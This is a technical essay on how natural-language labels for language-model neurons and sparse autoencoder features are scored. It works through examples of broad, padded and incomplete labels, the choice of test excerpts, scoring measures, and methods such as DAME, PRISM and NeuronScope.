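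Evaluators commonly show people the excerpts that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so "text" would score perfectly as a label for any neuron in a language model. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues say in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically look only at these excerpts, and that the results are unreliable.

### Four labels for one neuron

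We can calculate the score each kind of label would get for an invented neuron. The neuron fires on 20 of 1,000 excerpts, of which 10 are in Korean and 10 are HTTP requests. Its activation is 1 on these and 0 on the others. We assume the scorer makes no mistakes, so it predicts 1 for every excerpt that fits the label and 0 for the rest.

"Korean" covers 10 excerpts, and "Korean or HTTP requests" covers all 20 on which the neuron fires. A padded list covers those 20 and another 20 on which it doesn't fire, which might be recipes and song lyrics. "Not ordinary English prose" covers 200 excerpts, including all those that the other labels cover.

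With only zeros and ones, the correlation formula becomes

r = (N·b − f·c) / √( f(N − f) · c(N − c) )

where N is the number of excerpts, f is the number on which the neuron fires, c is the number that fit the label, and b is the number that do both. For the broad label on all 1,000 excerpts, this gives

r = (1,000 × 20 − 20 × 200) / √(20 × 980 × 200 × 800) = 16,000 / 56,000 ≈ 0.29

Now suppose the test uses the 20 positives and only 20 of the 980 negatives, picked at random. The broad label covers 180 of the 980, or 18.4%, so on average it covers 3.67 of the 20 negatives in the test. The scorer gets those wrong but gets the other 16.33 negatives and all 20 positives right. Its accuracy is 36.33 / 40 ≈ 0.91.

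The table gives the results of the same calculations for every label. The last two columns use equal numbers of positives and negatives.

| Label | Correlation, all 1,000 excerpts | Correlation, 20 positives and 20 random negatives | Accuracy, same 40 excerpts | Accuracy, negatives only from the broad category | Accuracy, only Korean positives, random negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Korean" | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
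| "Korean or HTTP requests" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded list | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| "Not ordinary English prose" | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

On the full set, "Korean" and the padded list get the same score. For a unit that rarely fires, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. That product is ½ for both labels, because "Korean" has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, and the padded list has the reverse. Each label explains 49% of the variance, just below the 50% mark that only 5,203 neurons in GPT-2 XL reached.

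The broad label scores far worse than "Korean" on the full set but far better on the sample of 40. Sampling raises the share of positives from 2% to 50%, which reduces the broad label's errors from 180 to fewer than four but keeps all ten HTTP requests that "Korean" misses. Balanced accuracy has the same effect as sampling because it gives positives and negatives equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each. On all 1,000 excerpts, it is 0.75 for "Korean" and 0.91 for the broad label.

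The advantage of broad labels grows with the number of triggers. If the neuron had four equally common triggers, a label naming one of them would have a balanced accuracy of 0.63. A broad label that covered all four and the same share of the silent excerpts would still get 0.91.

Padding a label barely lowers its score on the sample of 40, because few random negatives are recipes or song lyrics. An explainer therefore has an incentive to guess. Suppose it has written "Korean" and could add a second item to cover 10 more excerpts. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.75 to 1.00 if the item is right and falls by about 0.005 if it is wrong, so adding it improves the expected score if it has more than about a 2% chance of being right. With correlation on all 1,000 excerpts, a wrong item would lower the score from 0.70 to 0.49, and the item would need more than about a 42% chance of being right.

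None of the scores that Paulo and colleagues describe accounts for label length. They think shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to reflect this in future measures. A length penalty would discourage padding, but it would also lower the scores of correct lists, and it could favour "not ordinary English prose" over a full list of a neuron's triggers.

Taking all the negatives from the broad category lowers the broad label's score to 0.50, the same as guessing. It leaves "Korean" at 0.75 and lowers the padded list only to 0.94, because most excerpts in the broad category are not recipes or song lyrics. Exposing the padding would require negatives that fit the individual items on the list. Studies of near-miss negatives apply the same idea, taking negatives from the broad category, to real units.

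If the only positives are Korean, "Korean" gets a perfect score and ties with the correct label. No choice of negatives can reveal the missing trigger, HTTP requests, because the neuron fires on them and so they are never negatives. The disjunctive label scores 1.00 in every column, just as "Korean" would for a neuron that fired only on Korean.

### Ten excerpts per neuron

If one trigger produces all five of the strongest excerpts, the last column of the table resembles the test that Bills and colleagues used. Suppose Korean text activates the invented neuron slightly more strongly than HTTP requests do, so the five strongest excerpts are all Korean. "Korean" then gets a perfect score unless one of the five random excerpts is an HTTP request, and the chance that none is an HTTP request is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The padded list gets a perfect score about 90% of the time. Even the broad label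 gets one about 37% of the time, because each random excerpt has an 82% chance of not revealing its error.

Huang and colleagues make the same point with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the test can detect this only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share q of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

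Real labels with high scores had many errors of both kinds. Huang and colleagues took 300 GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8 and checked them on sentences written to fit each label and on text that activated each neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. The original scores didn't help identify the better labels in this group, as their correlation with the F1 score was −0.1. However, the scores only ranged from 0.8 to 1, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

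### Graded activations and imperfect scorers

The invented neuron is either on or off, but real activations vary in strength. When they do, a correct disjunctive label can score lower than an incomplete one. Suppose the neuron's activation is 10 on Korean text and 2 on HTTP requests. On all 1,000 excerpts, the correlation is then 0.98 for "Korean" but only 0.83 for "Korean or HTTP requests", because the scorer predicts the same activation for both triggers. The incomplete label scores higher whenever the weaker trigger produces less than about 41% of the stronger one's activation. A label that described the response to HTTP requests as weak could avoid this, provided that the simulator took the difference into account.

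Detection avoids the problem because it counts an excerpt as a positive however weakly the unit fires, so the two labels would still score 0.75 and 1.00. But EleutherAI found that weak activations are harder to score and tend to be less related to a feature's main concept. When the test includes many weak positives, a low score may mean that the label omits a trigger or that the weak activations follow no describable pattern.

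Real scorers also make mistakes. If a scorer wrongly rejects a share m of the positives and wrongly accepts a share w of the negatives, balanced accuracy is 1 − (m + w)/2. The broad label scores 0.91 when applied perfectly. The correct disjunctive label falls to the same score if m + w reaches 0.18, for example if the scorer misjudges 9 per cent of the positives and 9 per cent of the negatives. This could easily happen, because recognising that an excerpt isn't English prose is simpler than checking it against a list of specific conditions.

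In EleutherAI's fuzzing tests, the scorer did well on correctly marked excerpts but, in the post's words, "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. If a scorer approves nearly every mark, its score mostly reflects recall, which doesn't penalise a label for being too broad. EleutherAI makes a similar complaint about simulation. If the label is just "stop", but the feature fires on that word only when "don't" or "won't" is also present, a simulator can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

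Scores also depend on the scoring model. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller models gave lower scores in detection and fuzzing. In simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. A difference between two units' scores therefore means little if different models scored them.

Long lists give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If each of four items wrongly matches 2% of the negatives, independently, the whole list wrongly matches about 8%, which lowers balanced accuracy by four percentage points. Leaving out one of four equally common triggers lowers it by 12.5 points, so the longer list should still score higher. In practice, a long list can lose much more than four points, as did the expert's list of phrases that Parkhamchuk and Payne compared with "The phrase 'so far'".

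Two long labels from Paulo and colleagues show how much a label's score depends on the simulator's guesses. The padded label for the feature that fires on "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation, because in the sentences they examined the simulator predicted activation on "plus" and not on other words that might have fitted. The other label, for a feature that seems to involve movement, lists verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate direction, and it scored 0.04. The simulator predicted activation on "waited" in a sentence about people waiting for a Mr Smith to speak, and missed the real activation in "to close down".

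## Choosing test excerpts that expose broad and incomplete labels

A test can show that a label is wrong only if it contains an excerpt on which the label and the unit disagree. It can easily contain none, as an example in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens, but its label is just "Socrates". If the test consists of 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance that the feature fires on none of them. The scorer then correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on any token, so the label gets perfect accuracy, as would an unrelated label such as "Korean text".

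A larger random sample helps little. If the two triggers are equally common, the test needs about 60,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of including Los Angeles. One missed firing in a sample that size lowers accuracy by less than 0.002 percentage points. Zhang and Wang point out the reverse problem with features that fire on almost everything, where a random sample contains no negatives.

Paulo and colleagues avoid this in their detection test by taking the positives from a feature's recorded firings. Twenty random firings of the Socrates feature would almost certainly include Los Angeles. But random negatives remain a problem. Suppose that the label is "ancient philosophers or Californian cities", which covers both triggers and also one in every 1,000 tokens on which the feature is silent, such as mentions of Plato and San Diego. The label's precision is

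precision = f·R / (f·R + (1 − f)·w)

where f is the share of tokens on which the unit fires, R is the label's recall, and w is the share of silent tokens that the label covers. With f = 0.0001, R = 1 and w = 0.001, precision is about 9%. Ten out of eleven tokens that fit the label don't activate the feature, yet a test with 100 random negatives has a 90% chance of including none of them. EleutherAI likewise describes random counterexamples as a weak signal of precision.

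### Reading labels literally

Huang and colleagues used different text to look for each kind of error. To find the Type I errors of broad labels, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and write a sentence around each one. To find the Type II errors of incomplete labels, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those words fit the label. For the Socrates feature, the first method would probably produce Plato if the label were "ancient philosophers", and the second would find Los Angeles if the label were "Socrates".

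They randomly sampled the 300 high-scoring labels they checked from about 1,700, which covered the top 0.6% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. The labels averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. When they paired the labels with random neurons, the average F1 was 0.00, so GPT-4's labels did contain information about the neurons.

Mistakes by GPT-3.5 probably explain few of the errors. Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which they tested with a simple program instead. They also removed ambiguous sentences.

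The recall figure is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, whereas Bills and colleagues claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Such a label could still miss half of all firings. A Type II error also doesn't show that the neuron has a second trigger. The neuron labeled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" fired in a sentence about someone twisting a doorknob. One would need many more such sentences to tell whether this firing belongs to a second concept or is noise.

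The precision figure depends on which phrases GPT-3.5 listed. Each of the 20 phrases counts equally, however rare it is in ordinary text, so 0.64 is not the share of matching text in a corpus that would activate the neuron. With a disjunctive label, GPT-3.5 could list mostly phrases that match one item in the label, leaving the others nearly untested.

Many labels are as ambiguous as "years between 2000 and 2003". More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the words "related to". In "mentions of pizza and related food items", the related items could be other Italian dishes or the ingredients of a pizza. Other labels name a category and then qualify it, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron fires only on periods, its failure to fire on a question mark is an error if the label means all sentence-ending punctuation, but not if it means only periods. Readers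 can take such labels broadly or narrowly, so an evaluator has to settle on one reading before choosing excerpts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for labels than English.

### Labels and causal effects

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels could identify neurons that the model uses for a task. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. They tested groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or locations, on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. Labels about these four subjects make up 27% of the whole set.

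Replacing neurons chosen by their labels usually had no more effect than replacing random neurons. Replacing neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than replacing random ones, but much less than replacing neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by activation accounted for 80% of the effect, so the layer did contain a fairly small set of relevant neurons, but the labels didn't identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

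This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to edit a model using the labels, but it is weak evidence about whether the labels are broad or incomplete. A neuron could fire on exactly the days of the week and still have no measurable effect on a task about them, perhaps because many other neurons carry the same information. Huang and colleagues give some evidence that information is spread out in this way. A weighted sum of 16 neurons with similar labels predicted whether text fitted a label with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a weighted sum of 16 random neurons.

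### Finding near-miss negatives

The phrases that GPT-3.5 lists for a label can serve as near-miss negatives when they don't activate the unit, because they fit its label but not its behaviour. EleutherAI uses excerpts that activate a different feature with a similar direction, an option available only for dictionary features.

This should produce hard negatives if features with similar directions respond to similar things. Zhang and Wang found evidence that they do. Across 95,206 pairs of features from 136 autoencoders, pairs with more similar directions tended to have labels with more similar meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation is moderate, so some of the negatives chosen this way will have little to do with the label.

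In one of their cases, a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M has two neighbouring features, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. In the test text, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. An explainer might label either one "determiners", the grammatical class that includes both "the" and "whose". Testing that label on the other feature's excerpts would show that it is too broad.

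Ma and colleagues search for similar sentences instead of similar features. Such searches usually use an embedding model, which gives sentences with similar content similar vectors. The evaluator can then take the sentences nearest to the positives and keep those on which the unit does not activate as negatives. This needs no dictionary, so it would work for neurons too. Ma and colleagues report that such negatives are more effective at falsifying labels and expose biases in existing methods. We would expect this from the worked example, where the broad label's score fell to chance when all the negatives came from its own category.

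The component-based label format from Ma and colleagues should make this kind of testing easier, because an evaluator can look for near misses to each component. They combine the format with an explainer that repeatedly refines labels in a tree structure. The tree can hold several alternative revisions of a label, so one bad revision needn't spoil the final result. They report that both the format and the tree-based explainer improve label quality. But if an explainer revises labels against near misses, the final test needs new near misses, because the explainer may only have written exceptions for the sentences it saw.

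Researchers can also create near misses by editing text to contain the suspected trigger but not the concept named in the label. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) insert tokens into text and also have a language model look for counterexamples. If a feature labeled "reasoning" fires when someone adds "therefore" to a shopping list, the label probably describes the kind of text where the real trigger usually appears.

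These methods get negatives from different sources, and each will miss some errors. Sentences similar to the positives work well for exposing a broad category, but few of them will fit a wrong item in a padded list. A test for padding therefore also needs sentences written to fit each item.

Neither near misses nor positives written from the label can reveal a trigger that the label omits. If the label for EleutherAI's "stop" feature mentions only "don't", every sentence written from it will activate the feature, and the test won't show that "won't" is missing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also warns that tests based on generated inputs favour labels that are too specific. The positives therefore have to come from a search of the unit's actual firings, as in the second half of the test by Huang and colleagues.

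### Measures that register both errors

Well-chosen excerpts don't help if the measure is insensitive to the errors they reveal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks measures for this problem with two tests. The missing-labels test deletes about half of a correct label's matches, and the extra-labels test adds random inputs until there are about twice as many matches as the correct label had.

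The table shows, for some of the measures, the share of real neurons from vision and language models whose score falls by more than 0.001. AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs that match the concept minus its average on the rest.

| Measure | Neurons whose score falls when half the matches are missing | Neurons whose score falls when the matches double |
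|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% |

A measure must exceed 90% in both tests to pass, on these neurons and on simulated ones whose activations match a concept exactly. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC score overly broad labels too highly, as does correlation when it is computed on a mix of the strongest and random inputs. Precision and the mean activation difference score overly narrow labels too highly, as do versions of balanced accuracy and AUC that swap the roles of label and neuron. Plain accuracy and rank correlation fail both tests, because their values depend mostly on the many inputs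 that neither match the label nor activate the neuron. The measures that pass are F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that both match the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either.

A short calculation shows why balanced accuracy fails. Suppose that a unit fires on a share f of inputs and that its label is perfect. Deleting half the matches reduces recall to ½, so balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75. Doubling the matches adds false ones to a share f/(1 − f) of the silent inputs, so balanced accuracy falls by only

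f / (2(1 − f))

For a unit that fires on 0.01% of inputs, this is 0.00005. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases, however rarely the unit fires. The paper's simulations showed the same pattern. For neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra matches. For rarer neurons, some of these measures gradually stopped detecting them.

Tests with equal numbers of positives and random negatives also have this fault. Most detection scores for dictionary features are therefore too high for broad labels, unless the test includes near misses or enough random negatives to estimate w in the precision formula.

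The choice of measure also matters when the correct label is known, as in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* scored many pairs of neurons and labels, most of them wrong, and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88. Correlation on a mix of the strongest inputs and random ones got 0.66, slightly less than recall alone, at 0.67.

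The paper treats a polysemantic neuron as one that fires on concept A or concept B, so a label that names only A is too specific. But its missing-labels test deletes matches at random, which removes roughly half of the matches for each concept. A real incomplete label typically omits one whole concept, and the neuron may respond to that concept only weakly. Graded activations can make an incomplete label score higher than a complete one, so ordinary correlation could pass the paper's test and still fail to penalize a label that omits a weak trigger. The extra-labels test seems more realistic, since repeating it in the paper with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", gave nearly identical results.

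### Ranking excerpts by activation strength

A test that treats every excerpt as either a positive or a negative also loses information about how strongly the unit fires. Zhang and Wang propose an alternative, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). An explainer reads the 20 excerpts on which a feature fires most strongly and is instructed to write a label of at most 15 words. DAME then forms groups with high, middle and low activation from the remaining excerpts. The low group can include excerpts on which the feature does not fire.

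A language model judge answers 20 questions. In each, it receives the label and one excerpt from each group, and ranks the three excerpts by how strongly it predicts the feature will fire on them. The score is the share of questions in which it ranks all three correctly. Three excerpts have six possible orders, so random guessing would score about 17%.

This guarantees that each question includes excerpts on which the feature fires, but not that an incomplete label will lose points. Suppose the Socrates feature's two triggers are equally common in the high and middle groups and absent from the low group. A judge with the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" can always identify the low excerpt but has to guess the order of the other two, so it orders all three correctly 50% of the time. With the label "Socrates", it does so only 29% of the time, mainly because it ranks Socrates above Los Angeles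 even when the order should be reversed.

Now suppose Socrates always makes the feature fire more strongly than Los Angeles does. The high excerpt mentions Socrates and the middle one mentions Los Angeles. With the incomplete label, the judge puts Socrates first and guesses the order of the other two, which again gives 50%. The complete label also gets 50% unless it specifies which trigger is stronger. The broad label "Ancient philosophers or Californian cities" gets 50% in both situations if the low excerpts mention no other philosophers or Californian cities. DAME would need near misses in its low group to catch broad labels reliably.

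Zhang and Wang compared DAME with other scoring methods on 80 synthetic features, each with a known rule that made it fire strongly on one kind of scene, less strongly on a second and not at all on a third. They wrote a correct label for each feature and a second label that swapped the strong and middle levels, then checked which label each method scored higher. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A method in which the scorer predicts activation levels, as in simulation, scored it higher for 67. Methods based on whether the feature fires scored it higher for at most 22.

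The last result is unsurprising because both labels name the same triggers, so a perfect scorer that predicts only whether a feature fires would score them equally. The experiment shows that DAME can detect a mistake about activation order, which its questions measure directly. It doesn't show whether DAME is better at detecting incomplete or broad labels, because no label in the experiment omitted a trigger or added a false one.

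### Labels for dominant features

DAME also divides features by how much they contribute to a representation. The dominance of feature i on an input x is its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

Zhang and Wang average this over many inputs, sort the features into quarters, and sample 20 features from each quarter. They do this because a few features account for much of the activation. In the median autoencoder, which has thousands of features, the ten that fire most often contribute 7.8% of the activation on each input. An average over all features gives these ten almost no weight.

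Across more than 600 autoencoders, the judge ranked the excerpts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. About 65% of the autoencoders showed lower accuracy for the most dominant quarter. The difference varied a lot by autoencoder design. For BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs, accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed no significant difference, which Zhang and Wang think may be because the training settings left many features active at once.

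The 2.3-point difference is small, but it persisted in several checks. Dominant features tend to fire more often, so Zhang and Wang compared them with other features that fire about equally often, and the difference was still 2.1 points. They also tried other models as explainer and judge on six autoencoders. The dominant features did worse on average in every combination, by 3 to 19 points.

This difference can show up in one type of test but not another. Zhang and Wang chose two autoencoders in which dominant features scored 11.8 and 9.5 points lower than the others under DAME. They then scored the same features with a test that only checks whether marked tokens activate the feature, and the dominant features scored slightly higher than the others, by 0.1 and 0.4 points. Because they chose autoencoders where DAME had already found a difference, this comparison doesn't show how often the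 tests disagree.

Zhang and Wang take the lower scores as a sign that dominant features are less monosemantic, but worse labels could also explain them. A 15-word limit leaves little room to list triggers, so they repeated the test on 28 autoencoders with limits of 30 and 60 words. Overall accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2%, but the dominant features stayed between 4 and 5 points behind the rest, so the word limit probably isn't the cause. However, the explainer still read only the 20 strongest excerpts, and extra words don't help it list triggers it hasn't seen.

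Zhang and Wang therefore also ran a test without labels or a judge. They trained 210 autoencoders on synthetic data made from known concepts, and measured how consistently a single concept was present when a feature fired. This is the highest recall that a single-concept label could achieve. They adjusted it for how common the concept is, so that 1 means the concept is always present and 0 means it is present no more often than usual. The most dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, depending on the size of the dictionary, and the rest between 0.10 and 0.11. This supports their interpretation, at least for synthetic data. But the low values for both groups are more striking than the difference, because they mean that no single-concept label could have been close to complete for the average feature in these dictionaries.

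### Composing a test set

An evaluator who wants to catch both broad and incomplete labels could combine these methods as follows.

1. Set aside test excerpts that the explainer hasn't seen. Before scoring, decide how strong an activation counts as firing and how to read words such as "specifically" and "related to".

2. Draw the positives at random from the unit's firings, and record the strength of each one. A trigger that accounts for 5% of firings has a 95% chance of appearing if there are at least 59 positives. Add more from the weak end of the range if the random draw contains few.

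3. Collect negatives from ordinary text, from text that resembles the positives, and from sentences written to fit each item in the label. Run all of them through the model, because some will turn out to activate the unit. Those show where the label is right, and they belong in the calculation of precision.

4. Report the results for each group of excerpts before combining them. Missed positives show that the label is incomplete, and accepted near misses show that it is too broad. The sentences written for each item show which parts of a list to remove.

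5. For a single overall score, use a measure that passes both tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, such as F1. If the test contains a higher share of positives or near misses than ordinary text does, weight each group by its actual frequency, or state that the score applies only to this mix.

6. Score some deliberately bad labels on the same excerpts: one from a random unit, one with an item removed, and one that replaces an item with a wider category. If any of them scores as well as the original, either the test needs more suitable excerpts or the original label was no better than the altered one.

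## Splitting one label into several, and scoring the set

An evaluator who tests each item in a disjunctive label separately in effect treats it as several shorter labels. Some methods write separate labels from the start. The explainer then doesn't need one phrase that covers both Korean text and HTTP requests, but someone has to decide how to score a set that contains both good and poor labels.

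### Sorting the excerpts before labelling them

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, PRISM, that divides a unit's excerpts into groups and labels each group.

1. They run texts of 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages, through the model and average the neuron's activation over each text. From the top 1% of texts by this average, they take 1,000, spread evenly across that range.

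2. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into five groups. It places five centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.

3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 texts with the highest average activation from each group, with brackets around the tokens that fire most strongly, and writes one label per group.

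4. The embedding model turns the five labels into vectors, and the average similarity between them is the neuron's polysemanticity score:

P = (1/10) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the vector for label i, cos is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the ten pairs of the five labels. The name is confusing, because a low score means the labels differ and the neuron is probably polysemantic.

Kopf and colleagues applied PRISM to neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. The labels include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and a third about indefinite articles. The neuron may respond to three separate things. But a 512-token text about someone's experiences will usually contain some numbers and the word "a", so the same text could easily fit all three labels.

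K-means groups texts by their overall content, which may have little to do with what the neuron responds to. A neuron that fires only on the word "a" would still get five groups, perhaps one about cooking and another about football. Gemini might identify the marked word in each group, or write five labels about five topics, which would make the neuron look polysemantic. Something similar may have happened with a dictionary feature of GPT-2 small in an appendix to *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Its labels include "A person's name containing 'ib'" and "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis". The letters "ib" also occur in "IBM" and "fibrosis", so a single spelling pattern probably explains both labels.

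Averaging over 512 tokens can also make PRISM miss the trigger that produces a neuron's strongest individual activations. If a neuron fires with strength 10 on one token in a text and not at all on the rest, its average is about 0.02. If another trigger makes it fire with strength 1 on every token, its average is 1. Texts of the second kind could then fill the whole top 1% and exclude the first kind.

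The number of groups is fixed at five, so a neuron with two triggers gets at least three extra labels, and a neuron with eight triggers must have some of them merged. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the five labels may not include all of a neuron's concepts, or even the most important ones.

The labels for single groups can also be as broad or list-like as the labels they replace. Although the prompt includes instructions to look for "overarching concepts" and not to list the marked words, one group for GPT-2 XL got the label "Infants, food, and crafting". Another got a list that begins with apologies, add-ins, testaments and descendants and continues for more than a dozen items.

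To check the polysemanticity score, Kopf and colleagues asked seven students from two institutions, none of them co-authors, to label the groups for eight units and then rate how similar their own labels were, from 0 to 1. For a GPT-2 XL neuron with a PRISM score of 0.38, one participant gave a rating of 0.40. Ratings were much higher for units that PRISM scored as monosemantic, such as one whose five labels all mentioned time.

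This is good evidence that Gemini and people find similar differences between the groups, but weaker evidence that the score measures polysemanticity, because the participants worked with groups that k-means had already made. If k-means had divided the texts for the word "a" by topic, people and Gemini might well have agreed on five different labels.

### What taking the best of five contributes

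To grade a label, Kopf and colleagues have Gemini write ten texts that fit it, and they draw 1,000 control texts at random from another collection. The score is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen text written for the label activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control does:

AUC = (pairs in which the text written for the label has the higher activation) / (10 × 1,000)

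A score of 1 means that all ten texts activate the neuron more than every control, and guessing would give 0.5. Like other tests on text written from the label, this one can't show that the label leaves out a trigger.

The results below are averages for 60 GPT-2 XL neurons, 20 from each of three layers. The two controls come from an appendix to *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. In the first, the explainer labels groups of random texts. In the second, each neuron gets labels that Gemini wrote for other neurons.

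| Labels | Best of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Control: labels written from random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Control: labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single labels that Bills and colleagues published for these neurons average 0.64. Kopf and colleagues emphasise the comparison between 0.85 and 0.64, but five labels written for the wrong neurons score 0.65 when only the best of them counts.

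For these wrong labels, taking the best of five adds 0.13 to the mean. Most of this could come from the small number of test texts. If a label has nothing to do with the neuron, and the texts behave like independent draws, the standard deviation of its AUC is

σ = √( (10 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.092

The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best of five worthless labels should therefore add about 0.11 to the score by chance.

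A fairer comparison subtracts the score of wrong labels under the same rule. PRISM's best label then scores 0.20 above its control, and the older single label scores 0.12 above one wrong label, taking the wrong label's score as 0.52. This reduces PRISM's lead from 0.21 to 0.08. That is small for a sample of 60 neurons, where each average has a margin of error of up to about 0.09. When the mean of the five labels is used instead of the best one, PRISM's lead is only 0.01.

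Kopf and colleagues also varied the number of groups. When they used a single group, Gemini wrote one label from the whole sample, and the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the older label, so part of PRISM's advantage apparently comes from better excerpts or a better explainer rather than from splitting.

| Groups | Best label | Mean of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
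| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

They say the best score rises because more groups isolate finer patterns, and the mean falls because coherent patterns get broken up. The second explanation seems right. The first may be right too, but the best of ten draws is higher than the best of five even if the patterns are no finer. With the standard deviation above, that difference would be about 0.03, the same as the increase in the table.

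The scores depend heavily on which model writes the test texts. When Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote them instead of Gemini, the score of PRISM's best label fell from 0.85 to 0.58. With two other models, it was 0.61 and 0.71. The best label still scored higher than the older single label each time, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that PRISM consistently does better. But with all three replacement models, the mean score of PRISM's labels was slightly lower than the older label's score. When Qwen3 wrote the labels and Gemini wrote the test texts, the best score was again 0.85, so the drop doesn't come from using different models for the labels and the texts. Qwen3's texts may have matched the labels less well.

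The final version of the paper adds the share of neurons that activate more, on average, on texts written for the label than on control texts. The share is 92% for PRISM's best label and 65% for the older one. The same caution applies, because if each of five worthless labels had an even chance of passing this test, at least one would pass for 97% of neurons.

Another baseline, MaxAct, labels a neuron from the five texts that activate it most strongly. Kopf and colleagues give it an AUC of 0.53 on GPT-2 XL, but this is probably a copying error. The entry is identical to the one for dictionary features of GPT-2 small, including the confidence interval. It also lists a share of 11.86%, which is 7 of the 59 features in the GPT-2 small sample. The GPT-2 XL sample had 60 neurons.

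### Splitting the label instead of the excerpts

*NeuronScope* first has GPT-4o read excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and write several broad explanations. A second prompt breaks these into single conditions, each written as a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when". *NeuronScope* then embeds the conditions and groups those with similar meanings using the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN identifies groups as dense regions, so unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of groups in advance. The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's label.

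GPT-4o then revises each label in up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight candidates, and the highest-scoring candidate is kept. The score is the correlation between the actual activations on held-out text and those predicted by a simulator based on Llama 3.1 8B.

The table gives the ranges across four layers of each model, with 200 neurons per layer. These were the neurons that fired most often, so they may not be typical.

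| Model | Average labels per neuron | Correlation before revision | Correlation after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

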